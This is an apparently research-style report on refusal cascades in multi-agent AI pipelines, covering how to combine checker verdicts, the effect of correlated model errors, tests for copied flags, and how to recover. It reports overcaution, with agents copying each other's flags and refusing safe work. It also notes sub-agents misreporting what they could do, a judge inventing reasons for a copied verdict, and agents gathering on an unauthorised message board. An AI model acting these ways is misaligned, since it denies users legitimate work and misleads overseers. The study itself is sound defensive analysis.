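*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms, blind second readers found 82 additional cancers and recalled 612 more women. That is about 1,200 extra readings and more than six false recalls for each additional cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

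Independent reviewers also disagree more often, and someone has to resolve their disagreements. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied a Scottish service where the second reader starts blind but can look at the first reader's opinion. Pairs of readers with low agreement sent more cases to arbitration. On the researchers' scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, a pair at 0.4 would send 36 more cases per 1,000 than a pair at 0.8. In the Bitcoin audit, blinding the deployed judge raised the share of licit control transactions that needed human review from 50% to 100%. All eight illicit transactions also reached a human, up from about a third, but only because every transaction was sent to review. If reviewers can't keep up with that load, blinding itself leads to paralysis.

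Hiding earlier verdicts also deprives later judges of context. de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. They found no sign that this harmed patients, and suggest that newly qualified readers may learn from seeing the first opinion. Agents also lose information when a pipeline hides a better-informed agent's refusal. If an agent that is right 95% of the time refuses a request that a later agent reads as safe, the two judgments together imply a 20% chance of harm. A later agent that can't see the refusal puts the chance at 1.3% and approves the request.

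A designer can reduce this loss by passing on the attachment or account history that led to the refusal while withholding the refusal itself. That works only if the material still exists and the later agent can interpret it. The designer also has to choose carefully what to pass on, because an agent that receives extra documents only for suspicious requests can infer that somebody distrusted them.

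## How should separate judgments be combined, and what should agents tell each other?

When several agents judge a request without seeing each other's verdicts, the pipeline needs a rule for combining those verdicts into one decision. The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one, how common harmful requests are, and how often the agents make the same mistakes. Agents can also pass on more than a verdict, and some kinds of information help the next agent much more than others.

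### How many flags should block a request?

The table applies five rules to the running example, where 5% of requests are harmful and five independent checkers are each right 80% of the time. Total cost is for 1,000 requests, with one false refusal counting as 1.

| Flags needed to block | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Total cost if a miss costs 10 times as much | Total cost if a miss costs 40 times as much |
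|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 67.2% | 0.03% | 639 | 639 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 253 | 263 |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 84 | 171 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 138 | 532 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67.2% | 336 | 1,345 |

Majority voting is the best rule at both cost ratios. The veto does worse than a single checker, which would cost 290 or 590, depending on the ratio. A real veto can also block more requests than the checkers' separate refusals would predict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around an older small model. The stack refused 83% of safe requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate refusals.

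Engineers who combine yes-or-no reports from separate sensors call this problem distributed detection, and Chair and Varshney published the optimal rule in 1986. Suppose each of n checkers raises a false alarm on a fraction f of safe requests and misses a fraction m of harmful ones. If k of them flag a request, the pipeline should block it when

prior odds of harm × ((1 − m)/f)^k × (m/(1 − f))^(n − k) > cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss.

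In the running example, each flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 4, and each clearance divides them by 4. A majority rule is best when a miss is between 4.75 and 76 times as bad as a false refusal. Above 76, two flags should be enough to block, and letting a single flag block makes sense only above 1,216. The number of flags to require also depends on how common harm is. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the pipeline should require four flags even when a miss is 40 times as bad as a false refusal. If half of all requests were harmful, two flags would be enough at either ratio in the table.

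The same formula gives better checkers more weight. A flag from a checker that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, which outweighs clearances from two ordinary checkers. Each checker's cutoff for flagging should also depend on the rule for combining judgments. If one flag is enough to block, each checker should require stronger evidence before flagging.

Language models that judge other models' work often need a rule closer to a veto, because they seldom object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that feedback is invalid by about 6, while a clearance lowers them by only about a fifth, so a few flags should outweigh many clearances. The rule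 that worked best was to reject feedback if at least four of the 14 models objected. Estimates of the share of a model's feedback that was valid were then off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 under a majority rule. The researchers needed human-labelled examples to set this threshold, and a designer would need them for a refusal pipeline too.

They also had to decide how to treat missing verdicts, since the judges failed to give a usable answer 9.7% of the time. Blocking on at least four flags and approving on at least eleven clearances are the same rule when all 14 judges answer. When some don't, the first rule counts each missing verdict as a clearance and the second counts it as a flag. A pipeline whose agents often abstain can therefore become much stricter or laxer depending on which version its developers wrote.

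Most mistakes happen in close votes. In the running example, a majority refuses 55 safe requests in every 1,000, 49 of them by three votes to two. A human who reviewed only the requests blocked by that margin would see 59 cases and could reverse the 49 mistaken refusals. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports a similar pattern in panels of models that judge code, which wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close.

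Automatically siding with the minority would be a mistake, though. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which studies debates between models, the minority was right in only 175 of 686 split votes. GPT-4o, acting as an arbiter, did far less damage than that rule would have, but it still changed the majority's answers incorrectly more often (94 times) than correctly (70 times).

### What five opinions are worth when checkers share mistakes

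All of these figures assume that the checkers err independently. Let r be the correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always err together. The effective number of judgments in a group of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance by n, but if every pair has correlation r, averaging divides it only by n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the effective number of independent judgments. Five checkers with r = 0.6 therefore reduce the variance only as much as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones would. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

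To see how this affects the voting rules, suppose all five checkers share a single judgment, right or wrong, on 60% of requests and judge the other 40% independently. The errors of any two checkers then have a correlation of 0.6.

| Rule | Safe refused, independent errors | Safe refused, r = 0.6 | Harmful approved, independent errors | Harmful approved, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 67.2% | 38.9% | 0.03% | 12.0% |
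| Majority | 5.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Unanimity | 0.03% | 12.0% | 67.2% | 38.9% |

The veto refuses fewer safe requests than before, but it now approves 12% of harmful ones, up from almost none. The majority rule still beats a single checker, which errs 20% of the time, but by a much smaller margin. If a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the majority rule's weighted error total rises from 84 to 208.

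Real panels are not much better than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most human annotators did not choose. But even on the items where people largely agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

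*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

The effective number is only a rough guide, because an average over pairs doesn't determine how often everyone is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. That estimate rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that unanimous mistakes are more common than the pairwise correlations predict.

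Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items it judged. On those items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of nine votes was never right. The second result was guaranteed, because the researchers used the same nine votes to identify the items. Still, repetition removes only a model's random errors and makes its consistent errors look more certain.

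### How much do false refusals overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

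The only wrong answer to a safe request is to refuse it, so the relevant measure is how often models err on the same request. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to this. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. No firm saw another's decision, so this was not a cascade, though the result would look much the same to an applicant. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, and some firms had picked the same model.

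For refusals themselves, the best evidence is the overlap in *FalseReject*, whose test prompts look harmful but have safe answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. Even two unrelated models would overlap a good deal here, because GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the prompts. If GPT-4.5's overall refusal rate was 55%, the two overlaps imply a correlation of about 0.42. Five checkers with this correlation between each pair would be worth 1.9 independent ones. The estimate applies only to suspicious-looking prompts, because the test set includes only prompts that at least one of four models had refused.

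### Does mixing model families help?

Using models from different families helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models both accept a false claim. It used two methods to infer each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other method, that share was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

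The reason is that correlation is only one part of the overlap. If two checkers have false-alarm rates p₁ and p₂, both wrongly flag the same safe request with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers are each wrong 20% of the time, using checkers from different model families to lower the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong on the same case from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the checker from the other family is wrong 26% of the time, the chance is 9.8% again. Replacing a good checker with a less accurate one from another family may therefore gain nothing.

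Other measurements also show only a small difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Individual pairs vary much more. Gorbett and colleagues found that some pairs shared errors on 0.5% of false claims and others on 29%, so testing the actual checkers together on labelled requests is better than choosing them by brand.

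Some errors overlap much less. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines four safety judges that sometimes changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. For any two judges, both were unstable on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one was. Voting should work well against this kind of instability. It can't do much when a word like "kill" triggers a false alarm from every model. In that case, a different kind of check, such as looking up the ticket number in a database, is likely to help more than adding another model.

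### From a bare verdict to the evidence itself

Agents should report how sure they are along with their verdicts. Suppose half of a checker's readings are clear and right 95% of the time, while the other half are vague and right 65% of the time. The checker is right 80% of the time overall, and a flag with no further detail means a 17% chance of harm. If the checker also says whether its reading was clear or vague, a clear flag means a 50% chance and a vague one only 8.9%. When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, refusing is justified only above a 9.1% chance of harm, so a vague flag alone would not be enough. Reporting confidence helps only if it matches how often the agent is right. Even a meaningless number in the prompt can shift later agents' judgments towards it, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found with random scores.

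A reason gives the next agent something to check. If the intake agent writes "contains the words 'kill', 'delete' and 'credentials'", the planner can read the sentence containing those words and see that the processes are orphaned and the contractors have left. Reasons also show when several flags repeat the same objection, as when five agents all object to the word "kill". But an agent can invent a plausible reason for a verdict it copied, as the judge in the Bitcoin pipeline did when it cited regulations that didn't apply.

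Passing on the evidence itself, such as the attachment or log entry, lets the next agent reach its own conclusion but uses the most tokens. An agent could instead send its verdict, a one-sentence explanation and a pointer to the evidence, which later agents would open only when the decision is close.

### Abstentions that name the problem

The clearest test of giving reasons in a working system concerns abstentions. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Shopify's assistant for online merchants. A coordinating agent passes each merchant's request to a specialised sub-agent, such as one that builds customer lists. The sub-agents tended to answer requests they couldn't handle. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the sub-agent had no filters for age or gender, so it searched the customer tags for those words. The assistant then reported that no such customers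 existed.

Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to abstain in such cases and give one of four reasons:

- The request is ambiguous, as when a merchant asks for customers who "might be interested" in buying shoes wholesale.
- The request is clear, but some input is missing.
- The sub-agent lacks the ability, as with age and gender.
- The coordinator chose the wrong sub-agent.

Depending on the reason, the coordinator can ask the merchant a question, explain what is unavailable, or send the request elsewhere. The share of correct sub-agent responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%, mostly because of training, since describing the four categories in the prompt alone raised it only to 70.5%. In a separate comparison on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, up from 71.5%.

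Almost all of the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The sales analytics sub-agent, where fewer than 2% did, gave correct answers about as often as before. A wrongly labelled abstention would teach a sub-agent to decline work it can do, so the researchers used an example as an abstention only if four judge models all chose the same category. This rule raised the precision of the labels to 96.2%, from 90.5% for the best single judge, but cost about 20 times as much as using the cheapest judge.

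The study doesn't measure cascades, because the sub-agents reported to a coordinator and did not react to each other's abstentions. It also didn't test abstentions without reasons, so we can't tell how much the reasons added. But the categories would prevent one step of the cascade in the running example. If the worker had reported "missing input: confirmation that these contractors have left", the safety checker would have had no reason to count the report as a sign of sabotage, and the planner could have fetched the list.

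### First-hand flags, copied flags and clearances

A flag should also record where it came from. In the running example, labeling each entry "first-hand" or "copied" would have shown the reviewer that the four cautious entries contained only one finding.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a message format that could carry such labels. Agents label each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, and link to its source. For measurements and citations, a program can fetch the source and check that it matches. A planner that repeats the intake agent's suspicion would have to cite the intake agent's note, so a reader could trace both entries to one origin. Kadaboina has not tested the format on flags, and a match shows only that the agent reported its source faithfully, so an accurate citation of the intake agent's mistaken note would pass the check.

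Agents may not be able to label reliably whether their own flags are first-hand. An agent that reads an earlier flag before examining the request may sincerely report a first-hand finding, even though the earlier flag influenced its judgment. The software that assembles each prompt should attach the label, because it can record whether the prompt included an earlier verdict.

The log should list clearances next to flags so that a reader can tell how many agents reviewed the item. Clearances from agents that share a model should be given less weight, by the same amount as flags from those agents.

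### Blind first, shared afterwards

A pipeline can combine independent and shared judgment by having the first few agents judge blind, publishing all their verdicts at once, and letting every later agent see the record. Banerjee's paper on herding already contained this idea. Daniel Sgroi developed it in 2002, using the term "guinea pigs" for the people a planner has choose first.

The next table shows how a blind opening affects the total cost for 1,000 requests in the running example's long line of agents.

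| Agents that judge blind first | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 40 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 321 |
| Three | 90 | 178 |
| Five | 52 | 102 |

A majority vote of five blind agents has a loss of 84 or 171. Five blind agents followed by a line of agents deciding in turn do better, because the later agents still use their own readings after some close votes. These figures assume that errors are independent and that later agents weigh the opening verdicts correctly. If all the agents share one reading on 60% of requests, they will get at least 12% of requests wrong no matter how many start blind.

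Voting on separate judgments also fails when no single agent has enough information to judge. Suppose one agent sees the names of the accounts that the administrator wants to delete, and another sees the list of contractors who left in May. If the names match, the request is routine, and if they don't, it may be sabotage. Neither list looks suspicious by itself, so both agents clear the request. No voting rule can detect possible sabotage from two clearances, so someone has to compare the lists. Similarly, the harm in the sepsis programs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied showed up only when an agent tested the finished program.

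Agents can also do better work when they build on each other's results. In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025), agents worked in sequence, each using all the earlier results that had passed a check by several different models. Accuracy on reasoning and coordination tasks was up to 30% higher than with existing agent systems. The tasks did not involve flags, and the gain reflects the checking as well as the sharing.

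Agents can meet both needs by sharing findings before conclusions. Each agent would first record a verdict on what it has seen, then read the others' findings, such as the two lists of names, and record a second verdict. Only the first verdicts would count as separate votes. A second verdict could override the first verdicts if it named the facts that changed the agent's mind, so that another agent or a person could check those facts. This requires two judgments per agent and has not yet been tried on refusals.

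## How can a team detect a cascade and recover from one?

Suppose a pipeline refuses 30% of the deletion requests it receives, up from 5% a month earlier. An attacker may be sending harmful requests, in which case the agents are right to refuse. A model update may have made every agent more likely to refuse requests containing the word "delete", so that they all make the same error independently. Or the agents may be copying a few early refusals. All three causes could produce the same refusal rate and the same level of agreement between agents.

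Agreement among agents is just as hard to interpret in other settings. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) discuss OpenAI agents that gathered on an unauthorised message board, and note that hidden communication, common task inputs or independent discovery could each explain how the agents found it. To tell such explanations apart when agents refuse together, a team has to change a possible cause and see whether the refusals change too.

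| What the team does | If the danger is real | If the agents share an error | If the agents copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts examine a random sample of refused requests | Mostly harmful | Mostly safe | Mostly safe, if the early refusals were wrong |
| Agents judge the same requests blind | They still refuse | They still refuse | They mostly approve |
| The team removes an early flag and reruns the request | Little change | Little change | Fewer refusals |
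| The team runs the request through separate histories | Same outcome | Same outcome | Outcomes often differ |

The experts should not see the agents' verdicts, or they may copy them too. A team should also expect that more than one explanation may apply at once.

A team can find some shared errors without experts. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asked about each claim separately. If two models each accept both claims, a team can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. It misses errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer. A team could try it on refusals by asking separately whether a request is authorised and whether it is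 unauthorised.

### A test protocol

The following test measures copying directly. The team should run it on a copy of the pipeline, where no verdict takes effect.

1. Draw at least 100 requests at random from past traffic that people have confirmed as safe, and a separate set that they have confirmed as harmful.
2. Run each request twice, once with a flag from an earlier agent and once with a neutral note of similar length. Keep everything else the same and randomise which version runs first. Where an agent really did flag the request, remove that flag in one of the runs.
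3. Repeat step 2 with two flags and then three, because agents may ignore one flag and follow several.
4. Run the requests through a blind arm, in which agents receive the original request and evidence but no earlier verdicts.
5. Run the requests through about eight separate histories. Each starts with an empty log, and its agents see only verdicts from that history.
6. Estimate the spread number R by multiplying the rise in refusals from step 2 by the number of agents that see each flag.

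The figure of 100 comes from experiments with factual errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through teams of agents with and without an inserted error. Their estimates of how agents responded varied about a fifth as much with 100 paired measurements as with five, and adding another 50 reduced the variation only slightly.

Where the flag is inserted also matters. An error in the input that all the agents shared cut the teams' accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error that only one agent received cut it by about 2 to 4 points. A team should therefore test flags in the shared case file separately from flags in a message to one agent.

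Separate histories help distinguish copying from shared error because a shared error tends to recur across them, whereas a cascade depends on which agents happened to refuse early. If agents that can't see each other's decisions refuse a certain request 20% of the time, five of them will all refuse it in about 0.03% of runs. If five agents that can see each other's decisions all refuse it in two histories out of eight and all approve it in the other six, they are almost certainly influencing each other. Histories can also agree when agents are copying, for example if the intake agent flags the word "kill" every time and the others follow it. Removing the flag would reveal the copying.

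The team also needs to know how much the histories would differ by chance. Hashemi and colleagues, whose parallel song markets used a similar design, split their blind agents into random halves 1,000 times and measured the average difference between the halves.

A blind arm is useful only if it is isolated from the other arms. Wu and colleagues started two test environments that were meant to be separate, using the default settings of a coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, and found that one could read a file from the other over a shared default network. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network stopped this. A team can run the same check by planting a random string in one arm and trying to read it from another.

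Without a blind arm, a team can mistake agents' shared habits for influence. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how much each of three agents shifted the others' preferences for ways of reasoning. The measured influence was greater when all three had the same neutral instructions than when they had different ones, which Liu attributes to habits of their common model. The experiment was very small, and its threshold number is not R, because it includes each agent's influence on itself and so can't fall below 1. Measuring each link separately is still a good idea, since an average could hide one agent that copies almost everything.

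The test also depends on records that many pipelines don't keep. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a log that records abstentions, escalations and human overrides as separate events and never erases an entry. CHAP also has a "shadow mode", in which a new agent works on real cases without affecting them. CHAP is a draft specification, and nobody has shown that it prevents cascades. A log for this test would also have to record which verdicts each agent saw before it decided.

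### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's safety checker refused 300 requests last month. Experts who can't see the verdicts find that 60 were harmful and 240 were safe. The team gives the 240 safe requests to the checker again, once with the original notes from earlier agents and once without them. The checker refuses 216 with the notes and 90 without.

So the notes account for 126 of the 240 false refusals, and another 90 are errors the checker makes by itself. If other models also refuse those 90 requests when judging blind, the agents share the error. The remaining 24 refusals disappeared even with the notes in place, so they were due to chance. A team that ran only the blind version would have attributed these to the notes too.

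To estimate R, the team takes a fresh random sample of 200 safe requests. The agents that read the intake agent's note refuse 28 of them (14%) after a neutral note and 68 (34%) after a flag, an increase of 20 percentage points. Three agents see each flag and react about equally, so R is 3 × 0.20 = 0.6. Each wrong flag therefore leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) = 2.5 caution signals, including itself.

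The sample leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose the flag turned 46 approvals into refusals and 6 refusals into approvals. The standard error of the rise is then

√(46 + 6 − (46 − 6)²/200) / 200 = 3.3 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the rise runs from about 13.5 to 26.5 points, which puts R between 0.4 and 0.8 and the total between 1.7 and 4.9 signals. If a team's estimate of R were close to 1, it would want a larger sample to tell whether R is above or below 1.

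The same test on harmful requests measures the benefit of copying. If seeing a flag raises the refusal rate on these requests from 80% to 95%, hiding flags would let through 15 more of every 100 harmful requests that an earlier agent had correctly flagged.

### How human review turns caution into paralysis

Flagged requests often go to people, who can clear only so many. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and reviewers handle them one after another at an average rate of μ an hour, with random variation in how long each takes. The average time from arrival to decision is

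1/(μ − λ) hours.

If reviewers can clear 100 cases an hour and 80 arrive, each case takes an average of 3 minutes, including waiting time. The average rises to 12 minutes at 95 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 99. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. At 110 arrivals an hour, for example, about 80 cases are waiting after an eight-hour shift. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing review of AI output, uses a standard result called Little's law, which says that the average delay equals the backlog divided by the number of cases cleared per hour. By that formula, the next case would wait about 48 minutes.

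A cascade can overload reviewers even if it would die out by itself. Suppose agents would independently raise 40 flags an hour, and every flag sends a separate request to review. Copying brings the total to 80 an hour if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.6. Reviewers who can handle more than 80 flags an hour but fewer than 100 would keep up at the lower R but fall further behind every hour at the higher one.

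Mistakes in review also add to the load. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a queue is stable only if the average human attention that cases require, including later rework, stays below what people can supply. If 80 new cases arrive each hour and a quarter come back once because somebody disputes the decision, the reviewers again have 100 cases an hour to handle.

According to *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, a team has to choose its escalation rule and its number of reviewers together. When cases arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them, the framework's options are to add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action, or refuse by default. If the team blocks or refuses, every wrong flag in the queue becomes a false refusal and the pipeline stalls.

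Tired reviewers could make this worse. The queue model in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that the backlog doesn't affect reviewers' accuracy, but the paper notes that accuracy may fall as the backlog grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of waiting cases and how often reviewers overrule the agents, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A team worried about false refusals should also plant requests known to be safe.

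### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

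The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and in over 96% the car eventually drove on by itself. Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

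This was a common shock rather than herding. The cars asked for help because they all met dark traffic lights, and nothing in these accounts suggests that one car asked because another had. Hiding the cars' requests from each other would not have shortened the queue. The cars did affect each other physically, though. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. One stopped car could therefore stop another without making it more cautious.

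Waymo adopted the confirmation rule during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". Questioning at a city hearing in March 2026 revealed that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A team could similarly tell the agents in its pipeline about a known harmless cause of a rise in requests, such as a planned clean-up that will produce hundreds of deletion requests.

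### Stopping the spread and finding the source

Once tests suggest that agents are copying each other's flags, the team should stop new flags from spreading before it clears up the old ones. It could require a blind check to confirm each flag before other agents see it. With the running example's 80% accuracy and independent errors, the check would confirm 80% of correct flags but only 20% of false alarms. R for false alarms would therefore fall by four fifths, for instance from 1.08 to about 0.22. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to agents that create further agents, counting only those that receive authority to act.

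The agent that refuses most often may not be the source. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from the team's behaviour. Picking the agent whose output changed most was correct 43% of the time. Subtracting the change each agent inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%. In a related test, they restored the instructions of the one agent their method selected, and accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. These tests involved errors in answering questions, but the same subtraction could show whether a safety checker's refusals come mostly from the intake agent's flags.

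### Releasing a random sample

A refusal usually leaves no outcome to learn from, so the team can release some blocked requests and watch what happens. It must choose them at random, because people tend to pick the ones that look safest. Experts should examine the sample before the team releases any of it, since their review carries no risk and may be enough to show whether the refusals were justified.

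If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, refusing makes sense only when the chance of harm is above 9.1%. If the team releases a random sample of 32 blocked requests and none proves harmful, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below that cutoff. If a miss is 40 times as bad, the cutoff is 2.4% and the team needs 122 harmless releases. But if 17% of the blocked requests are harmful, as after a single flag in the running example, releasing 32 would let through about five harmful ones.

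No published study seems to have tested random release on agents' refusals. Attackers could also exploit it. If the pipeline releases 5% of blocked requests at random, someone who submits the same harmful request 100 times has a 99% chance of getting it through at least once. The team should treat repeated requests as one and limit releases per user.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or novel, or about which the agents have low confidence. A team should never release the following for testing:

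- requests that could help someone kill or injure people, including weapon designs and working attack code
- sexual material involving children, or anything else that is illegal to provide
- actions that nobody can reliably undo, such as sending money, publishing private data or deleting files without a backup
- changes to passwords, access rights or security controls
- requests with strong specific evidence of harm, such as known malware in an attachment
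- requests whose outcome nobody would observe, because releasing them teaches the team nothing

In the running example, the team could release the part of the request that kills orphaned processes on a test server, but not the deletion of the contractors' credentials, which a person should check against the list of people who left in May.

### Flags that expire

A flag could lapse after a set time unless an agent renews it on fresh evidence. That agent must not see the old flag, because seeing it may lead the agent to renew it. If one agent that can't see the old flag rechecks each flag with 80% accuracy, only 4% of false alarms survive two renewals, but 36% of correct flags are lost too. After three renewals, about half of the correct flags are gone.

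A majority vote of three blind agents would do better, keeping 90% of correct flags and 10% of false alarms at each renewal, if their errors are independent. Theory supports giving old verdicts less weight when circumstances change, but no published experiment seems to have tested expiry dates on agents' flags. An expired flag should lead to a new check and never to automatic approval, since an attacker could otherwise wait for the flag to expire. Flags based on conclusive evidence, such as confirmed malware, should not expire.

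### Appeal to an agent without the history

A user could appeal to an agent that receives the original request and evidence but none of the earlier verdicts. The closest support comes from *Audit Without Verification* (2026), which studied blame for faults rather than refusals. Auditing models tried to find where a fault had entered a pipeline. When none of the agents' reports named the true source, an auditor reading those reports found it 4.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when it read the raw documentation.

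Whether one successful appeal should overturn a refusal depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. If every refusal by the first agent in the running example goes to appeal, a blind agent clears 152 safe requests and 8 harmful ones of every 1,000 requests the pipeline receives. That is a net gain if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, but a net loss if it is 40 times as bad. If it is 40 times as bad, the pipeline could require two blind agents to clear the request, which would release about 122 safe requests and 1.6 harmful ones. Each request should get only one appeal, or users could keep appealing until an agent errs.

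### Clearing shared memory

Agents that keep notes for each other may keep reading old refusals long after the team has corrected the original mistake. The team can remove those refusals from the agents' shared memory. Sun and colleagues found that most models refused ordinary tasks more often after a history of refusals. This suggests that clearing the history would help, but no published experiment seems to have tested it on a team's shared memory.

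The team would also have to undo the effects of the refusals, such as the planner's shortened plan in the company pipeline, by restoring the state from before the flag and rerunning the later steps. CHAP includes snapshots and rollback, but a rollback can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

Clearing memory also removes correct warnings, so a harmful user who was refused yesterday may succeed today. The team should keep the full record where human investigators can read it and leave confirmed findings of harm in the agents' memory. It should then repeat the test with inserted flags. If R hasn't fallen, the next few mistaken refusals can fill the memory again.
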